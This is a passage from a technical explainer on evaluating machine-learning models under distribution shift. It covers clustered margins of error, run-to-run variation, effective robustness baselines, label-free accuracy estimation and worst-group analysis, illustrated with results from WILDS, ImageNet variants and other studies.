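| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.45 | 3.0 |

Labelling ten times as many cases at the same hospitals hardly reduces the margin, while spreading the same number of cases over 100 hospitals nearly halves it. If the evaluator has to estimate ρ from the ten hospitals, the multiplier of 1.96 is also too small. The usual correction for ten clusters raises it to 2.26, which increases the margin to about 6.4 points.

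Intraclass correlations (ρ) vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated ρ at 0.74 for arithmetic problems made from the same template and 0.037 for coding tasks from the same software project. A small mathematical model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the target score 54% of the time. Multiplying the interval's width by the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from other questions, raised this to 93%.

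An evaluator can also calculate a clustered standard error without estimating ρ first. If s with subscripts i and c is the score on case i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average, a formula equivalent to Miller's for large tests is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

If the model does unusually well on a whole cluster, the differences inside the inner sum have the same sign and add up. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) relates this formula to a statistical model in which all the scores in a cluster shift by the same random amount. That model uses a single variance for the shifts, so it is only an approximation if the cases in some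 clusters are much more alike than in others.

The design effect assumes that the clusters come from a very large pool. If a company runs five hospitals, uses the model only there and tests it at all five, the choice of hospitals adds no uncertainty. Qiu found that this matters for benchmarks with few sources, and that ignoring the limited pool of software projects overstated the variation in coding scores by 25–35%.

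### One test hospital

With a single hospital, the clustered formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero, because the differences from the average add up to zero. Qiu found the same failure with a related method, which resamples whole software projects to form an interval. The intervals contained the target score 91% of the time with eight projects, 53% with two and never with one.

Calculating the uncertainty also requires the variation between hospitals, which can't be measured from one hospital's data. If the standard deviation between hospitals is 8 points, one hospital's score estimates the score for hospitals in general with a margin of error of about 16 points, however many cases it has. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the margin could be as small as 2.

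The OOD test set for the WILDS tumour classifier has 85,054 patches, which would give a margin of error of 0.3 points if they were independent. But they come from only ten slides. Assuming a correlation (ρ) of 0.05 between patches from the same slide, they would be equivalent to about 200 independent patches, and the margin would be about 6 points. That margin would apply only to other slides from the same hospital.

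The measured gap can vary widely between hospitals. At the hospital Koh and colleagues used to choose between models, accuracy was 84.9%, a gap of 8.3 points, compared with 22.9 at the test hospital. The 84.9% is somewhat inflated because they stopped training when accuracy there was highest. But they chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, so 22.9 points probably overstates the gap at a typical hospital.

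An evaluator with only one hospital could use an estimate of the variation from earlier models tested at several hospitals. Qiu did this for coding tasks, and the published results of three earlier systems were enough to predict the spread for a typical new one. But ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across systems, so an estimate from other models may not suit a particular model.

### Variation between training runs

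Koh and colleagues trained the tumour classifier ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting weights. Accuracy averaged 93.2% in distribution (standard deviation 5.2 points) and 70.3% at the new hospital (standard deviation 6.4 points). If the two scores varied independently, a single run could easily have shown a gap of 15 or 31 points. The average gap over ten runs is more stable, at 22.9 points plus or minus about 6. The spread of the ten runs' individual gaps would give a better estimate of the uncertainty, because a run that does well on one test may also do well on the other.

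The mixed-to-test gap of 11.9 points for the same data is less certain relative to its size. The standard deviation between runs was 9.8 points for the mixed models and 6.3 for the original ones, so the gap has a margin of error of nearly 8 points.

This variation matters for claims about a training method, but a hospital about to install one trained model needs that model's score, not those of the other nine runs. Few developers can afford to train a large language model ten times, so a published gap for such a model usually describes a single run.

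Runs with similar in-distribution scores can also score differently under a shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ID data. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, 50 times with different seeds. They also fine-tuned the same pretrained BiT model, a larger network, 30 times. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

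| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |

The ResNet-50 runs had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the spread in their accuracy on pixelated ones was over 20 times as large. ID accuracy did not reliably predict which runs would do better on the corrupted images, so a developer who kept the run with the best ID score would be choosing almost at random for pixelation.

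D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The new-camera test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check suggested that its small size didn't explain the extra variation.

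Koh and colleagues saw less of this in WILDS. The average standard deviation between runs was 2.6 points out of distribution and 2.0 in distribution, excluding two datasets that measure OOD performance on small groups. They suggest that training on several domains and using a separate OOD set to choose models may have helped. The tumour classifier isn't a clear case of underspecification either, since its runs also differed widely in distribution.

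### Repeated answers and automatic graders

A language model can give different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise, as opposed to data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Asking each question several times reduces only the prediction noise. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. The evaluator should average the answers to each question before calculating the margin of error, because counting them as separate cases would make it too small.

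Another language model often grades the answers, which adds more error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that accounted for the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions. Adding more questions doesn't remove this error. Some of it cancels out of the gap if the grader is equally strict on both tests, but the grader may be less reliable on unfamiliar material.

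*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), a review, concludes that the field still lacks a unified method for such problems, so published margins don't all cover the same sources of error. When the sources are independent, their variances add. Suppose A's gap of 10 points is an average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. The runs contribute a variance of 3²/5 = 1.8, and the test cases from ten hospitals contribute 2.84² = 8.1. The margin is 1.96 × √9.9, or 6.2 points. Five more runs would reduce it only to 5.9, because every run is tested on data from the same ten hospitals. Spreading the same 1,000 cases over 20 hospitals would reduce it to 5.1.

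## Comparing models by their gaps

Suppose model C scores 90% in distribution and 70% out of distribution, and model D scores 75% and 65%. D's gap of 10 points is half of C's, but D is worse on both tests.

A developer can unintentionally turn a model like C into one like D through regularisation, which is any change to training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Weight decay, a common form, penalises large weights. In their survey, Yu and colleagues warn that strong regularisation, such as a large weight decay, may shrink the gap by lowering the ID score. If the developer of C raised the weight decay and ended up with D, the gap would have halved, but the model would have lost 15 points in distribution and 5 out of distribution. By contrast, a larger network trained on the same data tends to do better on both tests, while its gap stays the same or grows.

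Yu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to separate OOD ability from the part of the OOD score that comes with a better ID score. This requires knowing what OOD score to expect from a model with a given ID score.

### Accuracy on the line

The expected score comes from a pattern that *Accuracy on the Line* documented for image models in 2021. Across many models, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy along a nearly straight line when both are plotted on a probit or logit scale. For each pair of distributions, the researchers trained models independently on the ID data, varying the architecture, random seed, amount of data and other settings. They tested every model on both distributions and plotted one point per model. The experiments covered more than 3,000 trained models.

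The table shows how well a straight line fits some of these plots. R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Training data | OOD test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
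| CIFAR-10 | The test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other old methods fell on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer, changing the size of the network or using anything from 1% to 80% of the training set moved a model along the line but not off it. For the wildlife photographs, the line leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.536), although the paper lists this trend among its precise ones.

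A simple mathematical model in the paper shows how such a line can arise. The two classes are clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary at right angles to a vector θ. The probit of its ID accuracy is θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). The shift moves the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and multiplies the spread by γ. Substituting the new values gives

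$$\text{probit}(S_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\text{probit}(S_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any fixed θ, so the term is of order 1/√d and vanishes as the dimension d grows. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier that scores 90% in distribution would score about 81.5% under the shift.

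The derivation also assumes that θ carries no information about Δ, so models should depart from the line when this assumption fails. A network pretrained on other data, for example, might have learned something about the shift. In the team's experiments, networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the ordinary line for satellite images but followed a different line for wildlife photographs. The team guesses that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new wildlife cameras, but not with satellites, which always look straight down.

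The derivation also assumes that the spread of the data grows by the same factor in all directions. When the team added noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

In the tumour data, ID accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital do not follow a line. Among models with about 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95%. The spread remained after the team averaged each model over ten training runs. ID accuracy is therefore almost useless for predicting accuracy at that hospital.

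### Effective robustness

Where a line does exist, it can serve as a baseline. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as a model's OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the baseline predicts from its ID accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = S_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(S_{\text{ID}}(f)), \qquad \text{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b$$

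The evaluator estimates the slope w and the intercept b from ordinary models. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions and used 78 of them, all standard ImageNet classifiers, for this estimate.

Suppose the fit gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1. The shift then divides every ordinary model's odds of a right answer by about 2.7. A model with 80% ID accuracy has a logit of 1.386, so the baseline predicts a logit of 0.386 out of distribution, or 59.5% accuracy. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, it predicts 76.8%. The table applies this baseline to models C and D and to three others.

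| Model | ID | OOD | Gap | Predicted OOD | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90.0 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 76.8 | −6.8 |
| D | 75.0 | 65.0 | 10.0 | 52.5 | 12.5 |
| E | 80.0 | 59.5 | 20.5 | 59.5 | 0.0 |
| F | 90.0 | 76.8 | 13.2 | 76.8 | 0.0 |
| G | 80.0 | 65.0 | 15.0 | 59.5 | 5.5 |

E and F both lie exactly on the baseline, so a developer who improved E until it matched F could report that the gap had shrunk from 20.5 points to 13.2 after only an ordinary improvement in ID accuracy. G has a larger gap than F, but it does 5.5 points better out of distribution than its ID score predicts.

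Along this baseline, the gap grows and then shrinks as ID accuracy rises. It is 11.6 points at 20% ID accuracy, peaks at 24.5 points at about 62%, and falls to 1.7 points at 99%. A very weak model and a good one can therefore have similar gaps and the same effective robustness.

F is still the model to deploy, because it is right on 76.8% of the new cases and G on 65%. G is more interesting to a developer looking for better training methods. If G's advantage on the logit scale carried over to a model with 90% ID accuracy, that model would score 80.7% out of distribution instead of 76.8%. The developer would have to train such a model to find out whether the advantage carries over.

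Effective robustness can be misleading on its own. Model D scores 12.5 points and model C scores −6.8, although C is more accurate on both tests. *Accuracy on the Line* describes an extreme case, in which random guesses replace some of a model's answers. If F guessed among ten classes on half of its cases, it would score 50% in distribution and 43.4% out of distribution. The baseline predicts 26.9% out of distribution for a model with 50% ID accuracy, so F's effective robustness would be 16.5 points, and its gap would be half its original size.

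Taori and colleagues therefore pair the measure with relative robustness, which is a model's OOD accuracy with some intervention minus its OOD accuracy without it. They consider an intervention useful only if both figures are positive. For the half-guessing version of F, relative robustness is 43.4 − 76.8 = −33.4 points. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to make it misclassify them, is a real example from their data. They tested such networks on the worst of several neighbouring video frames. On one set of videos, effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for networks with the standard ResNet-50 design. Adversarial training had made the networks more consistent from frame to frame but less accurate overall.

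Most interventions in the study gave no effective robustness on unaltered photographs from new sources. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, and their gains were small. One trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points and one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection gained 1.1, but another model trained on the same Google collection lost 0.2. These differences are close to the limit of what such tests can detect, because sampling error alone is about 0.9 points for a model that scores 70% on 10,000 images.

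*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that changing the size of the training set without changing its distribution affects accuracy but not effective robustness. A gain in effective robustness is therefore a reason to check what the training data contain.

The baseline also has to fit the test. ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 network misclassified them. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and accuracy rises steeply among stronger models, so Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy. If an evaluator picks test cases by one model's errors, a single straight line would give false values of effective robustness for models on either side of that model's accuracy.

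### Where a better ID score doesn't help

Accuracy on the line does not hold everywhere, so the model with the best ID score may not have the best OOD score in a new setting. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) tested the pattern on a wider range of tasks in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine pretrained designs and compared ID and OOD accuracy on 172 pairs of image datasets. They saw a clear rising line for only some pairs. In other pairs, the models had nearly equal ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy, as with the tumour data. Sometimes every model failed out of distribution, whatever its ID accuracy, and sometimes the two scores had no visible relation.

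Wenzel and colleagues never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose, and they concluded that maximising ID accuracy is still a good strategy. ID error was the best predictor of OOD error among the measures they could take from a single dataset. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images, which developers often use as a stand-in for real shifts, behaved almost exactly like ID accuracy, so it added little information.

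Accuracy on another OOD dataset from the same task was a better predictor, adding substantial information beyond the ID score. Boglioni and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent relation between language models' scores on different OOD tests after removing the effect of ID performance. The two studies used different models and tasks. The other datasets in Wenzel's tasks often shared an obvious kind of shift, such as a change of drawing style, which may be why success on one carried over to another. A developer who relies on a second OOD set should choose one that resembles the target.

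Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found the falling pattern that Wenzel and colleagues had not seen. They used the tumour data and ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, from scratch, for one to ten passes over the data and with ten new seeds. In nearly all of the networks, more passes raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

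The pattern was faint because these models had similar ID scores. To get a wider range, the team trained 24 last layers at a time, with a penalty on any two that responded to the same features. Some of the resulting models relied on features that ordinary training neglects. In the clearest cases, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell, so the models with the highest OOD accuracy had somewhat lower ID accuracy than the best ID performers.

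Teney and colleagues then showed how an evaluator could miss this. When they kept only the ordinary models with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends disappeared. The points formed a vertical band with similar ID and different OOD accuracy, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The large differences between networks had hidden the smaller trend within each one. Testing many architectures doesn't solve the problem, because different architectures trained in the same way often learn to use the same features.

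They also found inverse relations in four of five further datasets. One is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which each type of bird usually appears against one type of background in training, and the pairing is reversed in the test. A model that relies on the background scores higher in distribution and lower out of distribution. The frequency example in WOODS has the same structure, so anyone choosing models by ID score would pick one that uses the shortcut over one that uses the stable feature.

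Noisy labels can also reverse the trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows, in theory and in experiments, that the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy can become negative when the training data contains both wrong labels and nuisance features, which carry no information about the label. For example, a flexible model might fit a mislabelled slide by relying on an irrelevant detail, such as a speck of dust. This would hardly matter for ordinary slides from the same hospitals, but it could cause many errors at a hospital where such specks are common. If the more flexible models also have better ID scores, the best model in distribution becomes the worst under the shift.

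The studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they compared different kinds of models. Wenzel and colleagues mostly compared different networks, and the ID score is a reasonable first guide for a buyer choosing among those. Teney and colleagues compared versions of the same network, as a developer does when deciding how long to train. If ID and OOD accuracy are inversely related across those versions, choosing by ID accuracy will miss the best OOD model. Choosing models this way is commonly recommended, but researchers who do so in benchmark studies can't discover that such models exist.

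It is unclear how often this matters. The tumour result comes from one test hospital, and different features could work better at another. Teney, Oh and Abbasnejad (2022), in a shorter first version of the paper with the same title, say that they don't know how common inverse relations are, and that future models might reach the best ID and OOD accuracy at once. They advise developers to track several measures, including performance on more than one distribution. A developer needs some labelled OOD cases to benefit from the trade-off, since a lower ID score does not indicate a better OOD score. As with any choice of model, those cases should come from a domain other than the final test domain.

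### Models with different training data

Calculating effective robustness requires an ID score, but when models were trained on different data, it is hard to say which test should count as ID. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from the web. The OOD test was ImageNetV2. The YFCC models generally appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when the ID test was drawn from YFCC.

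A made-up example shows why this happens. Suppose model A is trained on collection 1 and scores 80% on collection 1's test set and 60% on collection 2's, while model B is trained on collection 2 and has the opposite scores. Both score 55% on the OOD test. If the gap is measured from collection 1's test set, it is 25 points for model A and 5 for model B. Measuring from collection 2's test set swaps the figures. Each model looks more robust when its gap is measured from the other collection's test set, because its score there is lower to begin with.

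Shi and colleagues use both ID tests at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on them, the predicted OOD accuracy is

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x, y) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

The baseline is now a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is still the actual OOD accuracy minus the predicted accuracy. To keep the baseline from favouring either source, the team fitted the plane to models trained on each collection and on mixtures of the two, with varying amounts of data. In the made-up example, a plane with equal weights would predict the same OOD score for both models, and neither would appear more robust.

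The change removed most of the apparent differences among 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both. The ImageNet models' average effective robustness on CIFAR-10.2 fell from 3.9 points with one ID test to 0.6 with two. The average error in predicting a model's OOD accuracy fell from 2.2 points to 1.0.

Shi and colleagues report that the advantage of CLIP models also diminished. In the work of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, CLIP beat the trend for ImageNet classifiers on sketches by 36 points. This measure of effective robustness used ImageNet as the only ID test, although CLIP had learned from a much wider collection. The choice of test may therefore explain part of the 36 points, in addition to the sketches in CLIP's training data.

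The method assumes that the two training collections are more similar to each other than to the OOD test, which is plausible when the collections are web photographs and the test is a set of drawings. Captioned images have no class labels, so the team had to generate labels by matching captions to class names. Each further training collection needs its own test set and more models to fit the baseline. The method can't be used when the developer keeps the training data secret, so effective robustness is hard to establish for most leading commercial models.

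### Estimates without target labels

All of these comparisons need labelled OOD cases. A hospital considering several tumour classifiers may have thousands of its own slides but no labels for them. Researchers have developed many ways to estimate accuracy without labels, and the survey by Yu and colleagues explains the main ideas.

One method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses a model's confidence in its answers, scored between 0 and 1, to estimate its accuracy on unlabelled cases. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 labelled ID cases. The evaluator finds the confidence threshold that puts exactly 100 of the 1,000 cases below it, say 0.7. If 250 of 1,000 unlabelled slides from the new hospital have a confidence below 0.7, the estimated error is 25% and the estimated accuracy is 75%. A simpler related method, difference of confidences, treats a drop in the model's average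 confidence from ID to OOD cases as a sign that its accuracy has dropped.

Another method uses agreement between models, which is how often two models give the same answer. An evaluator can measure it without knowing the right answers. Earlier researchers found that when ID and OOD accuracy lie on a line, the rates of agreement often lie on a line with about the same slope and intercept. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 80% of ID cases and 59.5% of OOD cases, and another pair on 90% and 76.8%. On the logit scale, these points lie on a line with slope 1 and intercept −1. A model with 85% accuracy on labelled ID cases should then score about 67.6% on OOD cases.

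This estimate assumes that the model lies on the line, so it can't reveal effective robustness. It also ranks models by their ID scores, so the ranking is wrong wherever their OOD order differs.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 OOD image datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. A correlation of 1 means the method put the models in exactly the right order, 0 means its order was unrelated to the true one, and −1 means it reversed the order. They called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7. The table gives some of the results.

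| OOD test | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Objects on new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0 |
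| Tumour patches, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Faces, blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | 1 |

Earlier studies had mostly tested such methods on artificial corruptions. Nine of the ten methods worked on corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, but only four worked on corrupted ImageNet images and two on a 200-class version of that test. Many also failed on natural shifts. On the tumour patches, a hospital that followed the agreement method would have tended to choose the worse models. This fits the inverse relation that Teney and colleagues found on those patches, although the two studies used different models.

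The methods fail on faces because most blond people in the CelebA training data are women. Models learn to connect blond hair with women, then confidently classify blond men as not blond. A method based on confidence counts these errors as correct answers. The methods worked about as well as usual when Yu and colleagues formed subgroups by object category in another dataset, which had no such spurious correlation. They also suggest that NICO++ is easy because its shift mostly changes the backgrounds and leaves the relation between image and label unchanged.

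High values in the table can also overstate how useful a method is. On ImageNetV2, ID accuracy already predicts OOD accuracy almost perfectly, so an evaluator could rank the models just as well with the ordinary ImageNet test. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors either. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 15 points would still score 1, and it could badly mislead a buyer who needs 90% accuracy.

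No method did well everywhere, and choosing between them takes knowledge that the evaluator usually lacks. A method that compares the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of labels in the ID data had a correlation of 0.80 on the tumour patches, the best of the ten, but −0.96 on Waterbirds. Without labels, the hospital couldn't have known which of these cases it was in.

*ALSA* (2025) presents a newer method that estimates accuracy itself. Its average error stayed below 10 points on every dataset tested, while each of the older methods exceeded that on at least one. The paper acknowledges that no method can guarantee a correct estimate under all conditions. Conditional shift, for example, would occur if two hospitals had identical slides but pathologists at one drew tumour borders more generously. The classifier's answers, its confidence and its agreement with other models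 would be the same at both hospitals, so any method that uses only these would give the same estimate, even though the true accuracies differ.

An error of up to 10 points is also large compared with the error from a small labelled sample. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from a random sample of 200 independent labelled cases has a margin of error of 5.5 points, and it stays valid under every kind of shift. Estimates made without labels are more useful for deciding where to label. A hospital with ten candidate models could use these estimates to flag sites where the models' confidence or agreement drops sharply, and label cases there first. It should still label some cases at the other sites, because a model can be wrong without its confidence dropping.

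## Breaking the gap down by group and by distance from training

With enough labelled cases from a new setting, an evaluator can calculate a gap for each kind of case as well as an average over all of them. The average gap can be small even if the model fails badly on one group. Suppose a classifier is used to detect disease in chest X-rays at two new hospitals, A and B, and its accuracy for any given group of patients is the same at both. The hospitals differ only in their mix of patients (made-up figures, in per cent and percentage points).

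| Patients | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap | Share at A | Share at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, standing | 92 | 91 | 1 | 80 | 40 |
| Adults, in bed | 90 | 88 | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| Children | 90 | 60 | 30 | 5 | 40 |

If q with subscript g is the share of group g, the average gap is

$$\text{OOD gap} = \sum_g q_g\,(S_{\text{ID},g} - S_{\text{OOD},g})$$

For the same model, this is 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 2.6 points at hospital A and 12.8 points at hospital B. Neither figure shows that the classifier is wrong about four children in ten. Easy groups can hide a large drop, as the easiest benign datasets did in Fomin's study of malicious prompts.

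The formula uses the same group shares for both scores. If the two tests contain different mixes, the gap can have the wrong sign. Suppose a model's score falls from 95% on the ID test to 93% on the OOD test for easy cases, and from 60% to 55% for hard ones. If half of the ID test is hard but only a tenth of the OOD test is, the model scores 77.5% overall in distribution and 89.2% out of distribution. The gap is −11.7 points, though the model did worse out of distribution on both kinds of case. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring each group separately and then applying one set of shares to both tests, preferably the shares found where the model will be used.

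### Worst-group scores

If nobody knows the future mix of cases, an evaluator can report the score on the group where the model does worst. Koh and colleagues do this for CivilComments, a WILDS dataset of about 450,000 comments on online articles. The model classifies each comment as toxic or not, and the correct label is the majority view of at least ten paid raters. Earlier work found that toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless comments that mention certain identities. The dataset therefore records whether each comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White.

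Each identity gives two groups, the toxic comments that mention it and the non-toxic comments that mention it, for a total of 16. Splitting by label reveals differences that accuracy per identity could hide. For example, a classifier could be equally accurate on two identities, but its errors could be mostly harmless comments flagged as toxic for one and mostly missed toxic comments for the other. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and comments that mention none belong to no group.

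With ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the model correctly classified 92.2% of all comments and 56.0% of those in its worst group. Random guessing would get about 50% in any group.

A worst-group score is much noisier than an average. Across training runs, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for the worst group. Koh and colleagues used five runs for this dataset instead of their usual three because some groups are small. The choice of test cases also adds noise. A score of 56% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points on 100 comments and 3 points on 1,000.

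The lowest of many noisy scores is also too low on average. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on every one of 16 groups, and each group has 100 independent test cases. The lowest of the 16 measured scores will be about 73% on average, so one group will seem worse than the others even though all are equal. With 1,000 cases in each group, the lowest score will be about 78% on average. One remedy is to use half of the test cases to identify the worst group and the other half to measure the model's accuracy on it.

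Developers can also train for the worst group directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) looks for the model whose highest loss on any one group is as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,[\,\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\,]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and P with subscript g for the distribution of cases in group g. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) derives this from the broader aim of doing well on every possible mix of the groups. The loss on a mix is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when the worst group has all the weight. Likewise, the worst-group accuracy is the lowest average accuracy any mix of non-overlapping groups could produce. In the X-ray example it is 60%, the accuracy at a hospital that treats only children.

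Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group in CivilComments from 56.0% to 70.0%. The 14-point gain has a margin of error of about 4 points, given the variation between runs. Two other methods that Koh and colleagues tested reached 65.6% and 66.3%, which they attribute to showing the model comments from minority groups more often. Much of Group DRO's gain may likewise come from giving rare comments extra weight. Group DRO didn't help on the other WILDS datasets. On satellite images, for example, accuracy in the worst region was 30.8% with Group DRO and 32.3% with ordinary training.

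A low training loss on every group doesn't guarantee good test scores. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* reports that large networks without enough regularisation have a much higher test loss than training loss on the worst group. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that if one group has far more label noise than the others, the model may badly overfit to that noise. Wrong labels also distort the worst-group score, since a perfect model would score only 90% on a group with 10% wrong labels.

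### Searching for groups without names

Evaluators can only score the groups they have thought of and recorded. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for groups without using such records. They asked whether accuracy on the line, the tendency of models with better ID scores to have better OOD scores, holds for all parts of an OOD test. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of the test on which models with better ID scores do worse.

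The team trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each dataset, varying the design, pretraining and settings, and recorded which OOD cases each model got right. OODSelect gives every OOD case a weight between 0 and 1, collected in a vector s, and adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

$$\text{corr}(a_{\text{ID}},\,a^{s}_{\text{OOD}}) + \lambda\,(S - \|s\|_1)^2$$

The first term is the correlation across models between ID accuracy and accuracy on the weighted OOD cases, both on the probit scale. It is 1 if the points representing the models lie on a rising line and −1 if they lie on a falling one. The second term is a penalty of strength λ that keeps the total weight close to the chosen subset size S.

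The team used a random 60% of the models to select the cases for the subset, another 20% to choose between versions of the search, and the last 20% to calculate the published correlations. For comparison, it also calculated the correlation on random subsets of the same size and on the cases that models misclassified most often.

One of the datasets, Terra Incognita, contains photographs of wild animals from four camera locations. The models trained on photographs from three locations, and the fourth was used for the OOD test. The correlation was 0.89 across all 6,122 test photographs but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The subset includes partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the rest look more like the training data, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

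In the chest X-ray data, the models predicted whether an image shows any abnormality. They were trained on four collections and tested on 71,433 OOD images from a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, or 77% of the OOD images. The paper's appendix gives a weaker correlation of −0.46 for a subset of that size. All figures in the next table come from the appendix. The last column gives the rank correlation for the OODSelect subset, because rank correlation is less sensitive to a few unusual models.

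| OOD test | Subset size | All cases | Random subset | Most misclassified | OODSelect | OODSelect, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 10,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.37 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,000 of 6,122 | 0.89 | 0.89 | −0.24 | −0.77 | −0.22 |
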